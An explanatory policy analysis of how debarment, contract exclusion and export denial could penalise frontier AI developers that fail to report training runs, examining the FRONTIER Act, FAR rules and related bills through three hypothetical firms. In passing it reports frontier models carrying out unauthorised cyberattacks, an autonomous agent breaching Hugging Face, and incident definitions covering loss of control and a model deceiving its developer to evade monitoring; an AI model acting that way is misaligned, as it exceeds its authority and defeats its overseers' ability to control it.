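# Debarment, Contract Exclusion and Loss of Export Privileges as Penalties for Not Reporting Frontier AI Training

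## What must AI developers report, and what penalties exist besides fines?

Debarment and contract exclusion stop a firm from selling to the United States government, and loss of export privileges stops it from shipping goods and technology abroad. Federal agencies have long used these penalties against contractors who commit fraud and exporters who evade controls. In the past few years, lawmakers have begun to require the companies behind the most capable AI systems to tell the government about their models and about accidents involving them. The penalties for failing to report are mostly fines. It is still unclear whether the older penalties would work better against AI developers that don't report.

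### Training runs and who can report them

A training run is the process that turns data into an AI model. The model begins as a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly as they process text, images or code. A large run may use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, and the figure 10^26 recurs in American proposals. A very large cluster that sustained 10^20 operations a second would reach that total in about eleven and a half days.

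The size of a training run matters to regulators because the developer has to budget the computation before the run starts, while nobody can say exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A report on a large run would therefore reach officials while they still had time to ask questions. Recent events are another reason for reporting. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes frontier models (the most capable of the day) that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who argues that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary.

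A government could place the duty to report on developers, cloud providers or chip sellers. The developer knows the most, including the purpose of the run, the test results and what went wrong, but it also has the most to hide. A cloud provider that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer uses, though often not what for, and a developer with its own data centres has no such provider to report it. The chip seller knows only who bought the hardware. Officials already rely on both cloud providers and chip sellers in export control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim Commerce Department rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, and a promise by Nvidia to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

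President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposed federal replacement is the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports, and would sort firms into tiers by computation and money.

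The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A firm becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large frontier developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Because a firm must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion but has almost no revenue is not large.

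The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. That looks like a mistake, because the thresholds would need to fall if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation.

The duties accumulate with size.

| Who must act | What the firm must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before deployment or at the same time |
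| Every frontier developer | Report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary | 72 hours after learning enough to believe reasonably that one has occurred |
| Every frontier developer | Alert law enforcement to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| Large developers | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; renew yearly |
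| Large developers | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | One year after enactment, or 90 days after becoming large, whichever is later |
| Large developers | Send a summary of catastrophic risks from the firm's own internal use of its models | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule |
| Large developers | Commission an independent audit and publish the findings | Yearly; publish within 30 days of receiving them |
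| Very large developers | Answer the findings of a licensed outside verifier, which reviews the firm at least every six months | 30 days after receiving each review |

A "critical safety incident" can take four forms. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The third is loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

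The list includes no duty to report a training run as such. The disclosure statement comes closest, because a large developer may not even develop a frontier model without one on file. But the statement gives only the firm's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not what the firm is training. A run whose product stays inside the company might appear in the quarterly risk summary. A smaller frontier developer that trained a model above the threshold and never released it would not have to report anything to the government unless something went wrong. The 2023 order was stricter on this point.

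The bill also does little to expose developers that fail to report. It lets members of the public, including developers' employees, send confidential incident reports to the Under Secretary. The June 2026 draft that the bill grew out of included whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped them, so an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident. This would weaken any penalty, monetary or not, because the government cannot punish omissions it doesn't know about.

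### What silence would cost

A developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in may sue for the penalty and for an injunction. The same ceiling applies to a very large developer that obstructs its outside verifier or fails to respond to it. For operating without a current disclosure statement, the bill sets a flat penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. A court would probably apply this smaller, more specific figure, but the million-dollar clause could arguably apply instead, because it covers any violation "of this section" and the registration rule is in the same section. The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not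 to suspend one merely because its developer failed to report.

None of the bill's nine sections would penalize a developer for not reporting by barring it from federal contracts, revoking its right to export, or banning its products from government computers. The bill mentions government purchasing only where it overrides state law. States could no longer impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but they could still set rules for their own procurement of AI. A state could perhaps use that power to refuse business to a developer with a poor reporting record, though a court might treat such a rule as a forbidden reporting duty.

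The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was introduced on July 23 and referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte of California, hoped in September for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA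 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but at the end of November she had released only an outline. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses.

Rival proposals also rely on fines, or on the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where that breach began. The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion for loss of control, so its 72-hour rule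 would be more likely to cover a similar event.

Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department, which could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Scott Wiener, the incoming California congressman who wrote several of that state's AI laws, favours fines for breaches of safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The existing frontier-safety statutes in California and New York both rely on civil penalties.

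Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal, which she has published as a framework rather than a bill, departs furthest from fines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a federal charter to operate, renewable every ten years, and its executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. A firm without a charter would lose its whole business, which is far harsher than losing one customer or one market.

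### Three sanctions that take no money

In debarment, the best-known form of exclusion from federal contracts, an official bars a firm from new contracts across the whole government for a fixed period, usually up to three years. Suspension does the same temporarily during an investigation or proceeding. Both depend on the firm's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it with public business now. A supply-chain exclusion order instead keeps a supplier's products out of government contracts on national security grounds. Congress can also make filing a required report a condition of award, so that a firm cannot win a contract until it files.

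The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of commercial goods and technology with possible military uses, can take away a firm's export privileges. It can refuse a licence, or issue a denial order that forbids a named firm to take part in exports of anything under its rules. It can also notify a single firm, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a specific export. The rules also apply within the United States. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague has made a "deemed export".

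Another penalty would be to bar a developer from using government-owned computers, mainly the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Firms and researchers get access to these by applying or through partnership agreements, so the government could impose the penalty by rejecting an application or ending an agreement.

Whether an exclusion is meant to punish or to protect matters as much as its form. A punishment should bear some proportion to the wrong the firm did, while a protective exclusion depends on whether it is safe to keep dealing with the firm. Suppose a developer hides a training run for six months, then files a full report and dismisses the manager responsible. The case for punishing it is nearly as strong as before, but the case for protecting the government from it has mostly gone. Federal purchasing rules allow debarment only to protect the government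 and expressly not to punish, so an official who debarred a developer simply to make an example of it would violate them. The official would need to show why concealment from one agency makes the firm an unreliable supplier to the others. Congress could write a different rule into a reporting statute. Export law already serves both purposes, since BIS can deny privileges for a past violation and can also act to prevent one it believes is imminent.

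### Three invented firms

To illustrate the differences, suppose a law required every developer to notify the Commerce Department before starting a training run above 10^26 operations, and three imaginary companies each started one such run without telling anyone. Congress has not passed such a law.

Developer A builds models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses and consumers. It earns $30 billion a year, of which $300 million comes from federal agencies and about $9 billion from customers abroad. It would be a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

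Cloud Firm B rents out computing power and trains its own models. Federal agencies provide $12 billion of its $80 billion in annual revenue. It would fall into the same tier as Developer A.

Start-up C has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money and earned $20 million in three years, all from private customers in the United States. It rents chips from a commercial cloud. It would not meet the revenue test for the large tier, so it would not have to provide a disclosure statement.

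A firm's exposure to a sanction is the share of its revenue or inputs that the sanction would cut off. If every agency stopped buying from all three firms, Developer A would lose 1 per cent of its revenue, Cloud Firm B would lose 15 per cent, and Start-up C would lose nothing.

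## Can existing debarment law be used against a developer that does not report?

Congress might not need to pass a new law for agencies to stop buying from a developer that does not report. Agencies already suspend and debar contractors under subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, and an official could try to use it against Developer A for hiding a training run. This would have a good chance of succeeding if the firm had lied to a government customer about the run, but would be much less likely to succeed if it had only stayed silent.

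### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

President Trump ordered an overhaul of the FAR in 2025. Without waiting for formal rulemaking, the FAR Council, which maintains the rules, posted replacement text part by part. Agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. The Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) announced the new Part 9, which contains the debarment rules, on August 21, 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, told its staff to follow the new text instead of the codified one. The Commerce Department's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) gave its contracting officers the replacement language for the whole FAR and moved the starting date to January 15, 2026.

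On September 18, 2026, the Council proposed making the Part 9 changes permanent, but it has set no date for a final rule. The rewrite changes little about debarment. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the proposed changes to the interim debarment text as mostly renumbering. It also says that the proposal restores one ground for shortening a debarment that the interim text had dropped, and that both versions make breaking a contract clause about discrimination in diversity programmes a new cause for debarment.

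If the Council makes the new cause final, it will be a useful precedent for adding causes for debarment by regulation. The Council could perhaps do the same for AI, with a contract clause requiring firms to obey any federal reporting law and a matching cause for debarment. This would apply only to firms that had signed a contract containing the clause.

### Protection, not punishment

Under the codified *Subpart 9.4* of the FAR, the government may debar a firm to protect itself but not to punish the firm. The councils that write the FAR emphasized this in January 2025 by replacing "sanctions" in that passage with "remedies".

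This limit helps to explain why the procedure has so few safeguards. An agency employee decides the case, without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt, on the theory that the government is a customer choosing whom to trust. If the aim were to punish, the firm could reasonably ask for such protections.

A court could therefore overturn the debarment of a developer that did not report if the official meant it only as an example to the industry. The official would have to record a protective reason, such as that the firm hides safety information and agencies cannot check its models themselves. That reason no longer justifies debarment once the firm has changed its conduct, because the test is whether the firm is responsible now.

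### Does an unreported run fit any listed cause?

An official needs a cause to open a debarment case. One group of causes requires a criminal conviction or civil judgment for offences such as fraud in winning a public contract, bid-rigging, bribery, falsifying records or making false statements. It also covers any other offence that shows a lack of business honesty and directly affects the firm's present responsibility. None of these causes applies if nobody has taken Developer A to court.

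This could change if a reporting law had its own fines. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment includes settlements that create liability. If the Attorney General sued Developer A for an unreported run and the firm accepted liability in a settlement, a debarring official could treat the settlement as a judgment and then ask whether the offence showed dishonesty. Settling for a modest fine might therefore expose the firm to debarment.

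Agencies can also debar a contractor without a judgment, on their own finding of certain misconduct, such as a serious breach of a government contract, more than $10,000 in overdue federal taxes, or a false "Made in America" label. They can already debar a contractor for not reporting if one of its principals, meaning its owners and senior managers, knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery, illegal gratuities, false claims or significant overpayments in connection with a government contract. This duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment. It does not cover a training run that investors paid for, however dangerous the model.

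The remaining ground is the catch-all in *Subpart 9.4*, which lets an official act on misconduct that the subpart's list does not mention, if it is "serious or compelling" enough to bear on the firm's present responsibility. Whether an unreported run qualifies depends mostly on why the developer did not report it and what it did with the model.

Suppose Developer A's engineers miscounted the operations in a run that finished slightly above the threshold, then reported the run when they noticed the mistake. It would be hard to call this compliance error serious or compelling. Suppose instead that executives recorded the run under two subsidiaries to disguise its size and told staff not to mention it in writing. Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires a contractor to have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and deliberately deceiving a federal agency clearly bears on that.

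Developer A could still argue that the run had nothing to do with any government contract, and that Congress had already chosen the penalty when it wrote the reporting law. The official's best answer would be that an agency using Developer A's models relies on the firm to disclose dangerous capabilities and accidents, because the agency has no practical way to find them all itself. If the hidden run produced a model that agencies now use, it is directly connected to the government's contracts. If the model never left the research department, the official can only argue that people who would conceal this would conceal other things. I expect a cautious official to act in the first situation and hesitate in the second.

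### How a false certification changes the answer

Bidders for federal contracts certify facts about themselves, such as whether they have recent convictions or unpaid taxes. None of the responsibility certifications in the overhauled Part 9 concerns AI reporting, so Developer A could leave its training run unreported and still answer every question truthfully.

Suppose an agency asked each bidder to certify that it had filed all the reports that federal AI law requires, and Developer A's executives knowingly signed a false certification to obtain a contract. An official could suspend the firm on adequate evidence of fraud, without waiting for a court. A later conviction or civil judgment would be a listed cause for debarment. The firm could no longer argue that its failure to report was unrelated to government business.

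It might be harder to prove that a firm knew a statement was false than to prove that the statement was false, since the employee who signs bids may never have heard of the training run. The debarment rules partly address this by letting an official attribute an employee's misconduct to the firm if the employee acted as part of their job, or if the firm knew about the misconduct and went along with it. Accepting the benefits of the misconduct counts as evidence that the firm knew.

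The *FAR Overhaul* already contains a model for such a certification. Some bidders must certify that they have not contributed to another country's violation of an arms control agreement. A false answer can lead to debarment for at least two years, while most causes for debarment have no minimum period. But the requirement does not apply when an agency buys commercial products or services, and most AI models sold on standard terms would probably count as commercial. If Congress copied the arms control rule without changing this exception, the new rule would leave out much of what Developer A sells.

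Where the question is asked would also matter. Contractors register in the System for Award Management (SAM.gov), the government's contractor database, where they now make many certifications at once. According to Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), a proposed rule of June 2026 would keep only certifications about the firm as a whole in SAM and move those about a particular purchase into the solicitation for it. Compliance with an AI reporting law is a fact about the firm, so a certification of it would fit in SAM, where one false entry could affect many bids.

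### Developer A goes through the process

Suppose the Commerce Department finds that Developer A did not report a training run, along with emails showing that executives hid it. Staff refer the matter to the suspending and debarring official, who makes these decisions for the agency. If several agencies have an interest, the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee decides which one leads. It might choose the Defense Department if that is Developer A's largest federal customer, even though Commerce discovered the problem.

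The official may first send a "pre-notice letter" that raises the concern without excluding the firm. Maynard Nexsen's *FAR Council Publishes Final Rule to Update Suspension and Debarment Procedures* points out that an official can skip this step and go straight to a notice of proposed debarment, which shuts the firm out of new contracts at once. Developer A would then be excluded before it had a chance to defend itself.

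The notice must give the reasons and the cause the official relies on. Developer A has 30 days to respond with specific facts, not just a general denial, and must list its affiliates and any related proceedings. If the response raises a genuine dispute about an important fact, Developer A can appear with a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The size of the training run could easily become such a dispute, because Commerce might estimate it from electricity use and chip purchases, while Developer A would hold the computing logs.

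Unless there is already a conviction or judgment, the agency must establish the cause for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the cause more likely than not exists. Once the agency has done so, Developer A must show that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official has 45 days from the close of the record to decide, and can extend the deadline for good cause.

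The rules list 17 factors for the official to weigh, the last of which covers anything else relevant. Some concern what the firm did before the government got involved, such as whether it had effective controls and whether it reported the problem itself in good time. A developer has a much better case if it admits to the run before anyone finds it, which gives it some reason to come forward early.

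But many of the factors count in a firm's favor if it fixes problems after being caught. Developer A could file the missing report, pay any fines, dismiss the executives responsible, set up a compliance office and cooperate with the investigation, then argue that agencies have nothing left to fear. Because officials may not use debarment as punishment, they would find this hard to answer unless the concealment was widespread or senior management had tolerated it. The main weakness of existing debarment law as a deterrent is that a firm can hide a training run and still have a good chance of avoiding the full penalty by behaving well once caught.

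Many such cases could end in an administrative agreement, a published settlement in which the firm accepts conditions and remains eligible for contracts. This might be more useful than debarment for AI reporting, because Developer A could agree to report every large run and admit an outside monitor, which would give the government the information it wanted. The firm could instead accept a voluntary exclusion, which has the same government-wide effect as debarment.

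If the official debars Developer A, the period should match the seriousness of the cause and generally should not exceed three years, including any time the firm has already spent suspended. The official can extend the period if necessary to protect the government, but not solely on the facts that justified the original decision, and can shorten it, for example after a genuine change of ownership or management.

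Suspension is the faster route when the investigation is unfinished. It requires only adequate evidence and a need for immediate action, and the firm gets its 30 days to respond after the suspension begins. A formal finding by a federal body counts as adequate evidence. If the Commerce Department formally found that Developer A had broken the reporting law, an official could rely on that finding for the facts but would still have to decide whether the breach was serious enough. A suspension normally ends after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, though a prosecutor can request a six-month extension.

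### What the firm would lose

The agency must enter a debarment in SAM.gov within three working days. The public record lists the firm, the cause and the end date. Contracting officers check it after they receive bids and again just before they award a contract. The exclusion applies across the executive branch, and agencies must also recognise it when they award federal grants, loans and cooperative agreements. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) brought the contract and grant procedures closer together, but agencies already recognised exclusions made under either procedure.

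Debarment covers all of a firm's divisions unless the official limits it. It does not automatically cover affiliates, which are separate companies under common control. To include an affiliate, the official must name it and give it notice and a chance to respond. If a developer trains models in one company and sells them to agencies through another, and the official names only the training company, the sales company can keep bidding. The developer would gain little by creating a new company with the same managers after the debarment, because the rules treat that as a sign of common control.

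Agencies may continue existing contracts unless the agency head decides otherwise, but they cannot add new work or exercise options to extend them. They also cannot place new orders under Federal Supply Schedule contracts, which let any agency buy from a catalogue at agreed prices.

Suppose $200 million of Developer A's $300 million in annual federal revenue comes from contracts with two years left to run, and $100 million from schedule orders. A three-year debarment would cost it all three years of schedule orders and the final year of contract revenue, or $500 million. Its total revenue over the same period is $90 billion, so the loss would be a little over half of one per cent. But many federal contracts have a short initial term followed by yearly options. If the options on Developer A's contracts came up for renewal after six months, the loss would rise to $800 million.

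Developer A could also keep some government business through other firms. A government contractor generally may not sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a debarred company, except for commercially available off-the-shelf items. A standard subscription to Developer A's chatbot might qualify for that exception, so a consulting firm could perhaps keep using it in government work. A version built specially for the military probably would not qualify.

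Another gap is "other transaction agreements", which defence agencies use to develop prototypes with technology companies outside the normal purchasing rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Long Awaited Final Rule* reports that the Council declined to extend subpart 9.4 to these agreements because the FAR does not govern them. The grant-side rules, which cover many kinds of agreement other than contracts, might still exclude a debarred developer. But an agency that wanted to keep working with the firm could more easily argue that the debarment did not apply.

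Finally, an agency head or someone they designate can make an exception for a debarred firm by stating in writing the "compelling reasons" for continuing to do business with it. The exception applies to that agency alone, so the Defense Department could keep buying from Developer A while the Education Department could not. Subpart 9.4 does not define a compelling reason, but the Defense Department's own purchasing rules have long given examples, such as a product that no other firm can supply or a need of national defence. A frontier developer would fit both more easily than most contractors.

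### Other legal ways to turn a developer away

Debarment under subpart 9.4 is discretionary, so the official may decide not to debar a firm even when a cause exists. Congress can instead write the exclusion into a statute that sets its own conditions and period. Agencies then list the firm in SAM.gov as ineligible, and the rules about present responsibility do not apply.

If the Secretary of Defense finds that a university has a policy of keeping out military recruiters or officer training programmes, federal law requires the Defense Department and several other agencies to stop giving it contracts and terminate existing ones, with exceptions for small and commercial purchases. This applies even if the university is honest and reliable. The university regains eligibility when it drops the policy. Congress could treat an unreported training run the same way, without requiring an official to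 show that the developer was a risky supplier.

Statutory exclusions can also have stricter conditions for waivers. Agencies may not contract with "inverted" corporations, which are American businesses that have reincorporated abroad, usually to reduce their taxes. An agency head can waive the ban for a specific contract in the interest of national security, but must report the waiver to Congress.

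A contracting officer can also reject a firm for a single contract. Before awarding any contract, the officer must find that the winning firm is responsible, and must reject it if this is not clear. The officer can consider integrity, so an officer who knew about Developer A's hidden training run could reject the firm.

| Type of exclusion | Who decides | What the decision requires | Reach | Duration |
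|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary debarment | Suspending and debarring official | A cause and a present need to protect the government | Whole executive branch | Usually up to three years |
| Suspension | Suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence and a need for immediate action | Whole executive branch | Up to 18 months, or longer once legal proceedings begin |
| Statutory ineligibility | Congress sets the rule; an official applies it | Whatever the statute specifies | Whatever the statute specifies | Whatever the statute specifies |
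| Finding that a bidder is not responsible | Contracting officer | No clear indication that the bidder is responsible | One contract | That award only |

The finding does not bind other contracting officers, but they can see it if it is recorded in a federal database. The officer who made it must record it there within three working days if the contract is above a set value and they based the finding on the firm's integrity or past performance. The Small Business Administration can protect a small business by certifying that it is competent, and the officer must then award it the contract.

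According to Crowell's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new wording, the overhaul deleted a provision that let contracting officers set special standards of responsibility for a particular purchase, such as one that called for unusual expertise. An officer buying an AI system might have tried to use that provision to require a clean reporting record. An agency could still write reporting requirements into the contract itself, but it would have to justify them as part of what it was buying.

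### Exclusion without the process

Officials sometimes shut a firm out of contracts without debarring it, suspending it or issuing a formal supply-chain exclusion order, which lawyers call de facto debarment. A court may find de facto debarment when an agency has said it will not do business with a firm, or has shown this by repeatedly rejecting it. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), contracting officers had turned down a military supplier because an audit questioned its integrity, but nobody had told the firm about the accusation. A federal appeals court held that the firm should have had notice and a chance to respond.

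Congress required the Air Force to keep a Contractor Responsibility Watch List of companies with poor records on space contracts. A listed company needs a senior official's approval to win new Air Force space work. PubKGroup's *The Air Force "Contractor Responsibility Watch List"* asks in its headline whether this is de facto debarment for space companies. Congress provided that a listing should not count as debarment. But a company that does most of its business with military space programmes could lose nearly as much from a listing as from formal debarment, without subpart 9.4's notice, standard of proof or usual three-year limit.

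An agency could keep a similar list of AI developers that fail to report. This would be quicker than debarment, and the agency would not need to decide whether failure to report falls under the catch-all ground. It would also be easier to abuse, since officials could list a developer for criticising the government and claim that it had failed to report. The developer might struggle to prove in court that it had been blacklisted, because agencies often have several AI models to choose from and losing one contract to a competitor would not show this.

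## Which laws already deny contracts to firms that fail to report?

Congress could avoid the doubts about subpart 9.4 by writing the consequence into the reporting law. If a filed report is a condition of award, the contracting officer only has to check that it is on file, not judge the firm's character. Federal law already sets this kind of condition for an annual form about veterans and for cybersecurity assessments in defence contracting. Some older laws go further and shut out firms that commit pollution offences or hide information from the federal health programmes.

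### A missing form

Under 31 U.S.C. 1354, which Congress passed in 1998, an agency may not spend appropriated money on a new contract with a firm that was required to file a VETS-4212 report for the previous fiscal year and did not. Federal contractors use this annual report to tell the Labor Department how many protected veterans they employ and how many they have hired. The reporting requirement and the bar apply only to contracts above a threshold, which was $150,000 for many years and has since been adjusted for inflation. The bar ends on the day the firm files.

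The prohibition involves no hearing, minimum period or fine, and it applies whatever a firm's reason for not filing the form. Contracting officers can check the Labor Department's list of firms that have filed. They have a reason to do so, because the prohibition applies to the agency's money and an officer who ignores it is misspending public funds.

Both the duty to file and the bar on contracts are set by statute, so President Trump's revocation in January 2025 of an older executive order on affirmative action by contractors did not affect them. Their effect on compliance is harder to establish. The Labor Department knows who filed, but there seems to be no public count of the firms that should have filed and didn't, or of the contracts the rule has delayed.

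The bar has the same gap as the arms control certification, because the FAR has long listed section 1354 among the laws that do not apply when an agency buys commercial products or services.

### A score on file before the award

Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For several years they only had to promise to do so. Since November 2020, the Defense Department has required many bidders to have a recent assessment score in a government database before they can win a contract. At first the rule set no minimum score, so it excluded firms for failing to post a score but not for posting a very low one.

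The department has since added the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. A bidder now needs a current CMMC status at the level the contract requires, and a senior official must affirm every year that the firm still complies. Many firms could assess themselves in the first year, but the regulations scheduled a second phase for November 10, 2026, when many contracts involving more sensitive information would start to require an outside assessor. Lawmakers are treating the programme as permanent, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal 2027 defence bill lists grants to help small businesses pay for certification.

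A filing condition can get a firm to file, but it doesn't ensure that the filing is accurate. For example, in January 2021 MorseCorp, a Massachusetts defence contractor, posted a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the firm that its real score was minus 142. MorseCorp did not correct the posted score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million in a settlement.

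The government learned of this from the firm's head of security, who sued under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from firms that knowingly cheat it, gives whistleblowers a share of the money and protects them from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. If filing an AI report were a condition of federal contracts, an employee who knew the report was false might be able to use the False Claims Act, but only if their employer sold to the government.

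### Convictions for concealment

Section 306 of the Clean Air Act and section 508 of the Clean Water Act bar agencies from awarding certain contracts to polluters after a criminal conviction. The bar starts automatically on conviction, without the weighing of factors that subpart 9.4 requires, and lasts until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the firm has corrected the condition that led to the conviction.

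Some of these convictions are for failing to report. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly fail to file a required report, omit material information, or fail to notify the authorities as the Act requires. A firm convicted of one of these offences must also correct any underlying pollution violation before the bar can end. A plant that hid excess emissions therefore has to reduce them as well as file the paperwork.

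The Clean Water Act bars firms from government contracts after convictions for false statements and for breaking reporting requirements in permits, among other offences. But failing to notify the government of an oil spill is a crime under a different section, and a conviction under that section does not trigger the bar.

These laws treat reporting offences seriously, but they would be awkward to copy for AI. A prosecutor must first prove a crime, which could take years. The bar also covers only contracts performed at the facility where the violation occurred, if the convicted firm owns, leases or supervises it. If Developer A trained its unreported model at a data centre in Texas and served its federal customers from another in Virginia, a rule copied from the Clean Water Act would let it keep those customers' contracts. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA extend the bar to a firm's other facilities,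 which would work better. The President can exempt a contract from either law in the country's paramount interest, but must notify Congress.

It is difficult to tell how much these bars improve reporting, because the same conviction can bring fines and prison sentences.

### Refusing to open the books

The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude hospitals, clinics, suppliers and individuals from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. Under 42 U.S.C. 1320a-7(b), the grounds include failing to disclose required information about ownership, failing to supply requested information about subcontractors, and failing to give inspectors immediate access to records. The regulations generally give a provider 24 hours to produce records for the department's Inspector General or show a compelling reason why it can't.

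Exclusion stops payments, so it is not strictly a condition of award, but it is much more severe. The programmes will not pay for anything the excluded provider supplies, even if someone else submits the bill, and most hospitals could not survive without Medicare patients.

The Inspector General can choose whether to exclude a provider on these grounds, and rarely does. Most exclusions follow criminal convictions or the loss of a professional licence. Exclusions for failing to report may be rare because the threat is serious enough that providers comply, or because officials hesitate to close a hospital over missing records.

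Under the rule on access to records, an individual's exclusion can last as long as the refusal did, plus up to 90 days. An entity can be excluded for longer, depending on the circumstances. The excluded party has to apply for reinstatement.

### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's AI suppliers

The closest AI equivalent in Congress is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced on September 29, 2026. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) said it combines new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms.

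S. 5601 would cover a company that has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting its affiliates, or use a model from a company that did. This spending threshold matches the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer, but S. 5601 has no revenue test.

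Covered companies would report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent the theft of models and their weights. They would also report known or suspected incidents affecting the security of their models, such as espionage or sabotage. They would submit all this with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. Companies would have 72 hours to give notice of anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

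None of this requires developers to report training runs. A developer could describe its security measures accurately without mentioning that it had started a run above 10^26 operations. The 72-hour rule is broader because it covers any "information, incident or development" that presents an acute risk. That might include a dangerous capability found during training, but it would not include a large run that went smoothly.

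The Vanguard USA describes no fine, termination or period of ineligibility for a firm that does not comply. The consequences would depend on ordinary contract law and on regulations that the Secretary would have to issue within 180 days. A contracting officer could probably reject a bid that lacked the required information. If a firm stopped recertifying after winning the contract, the department could treat this as a breach and, in a serious case, terminate the contract. A knowingly false report could lead to a False Claims Act suit or to suspension and debarment. But nothing in the published description would stop the department from overlooking a late recertification from a supplier it depended on.

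The 90-day cycle is the bill's most useful feature. The Labor Department can use a list of contracts to work out who owes a veterans' report, but an agency can't tell that a developer owes a report on a training run the agency has never heard of. If every covered supplier must file every 90 days, whether or not anything has happened, a missing report is obvious. A supplier that wants to hide something then has to file a false statement, which is much riskier than saying nothing.

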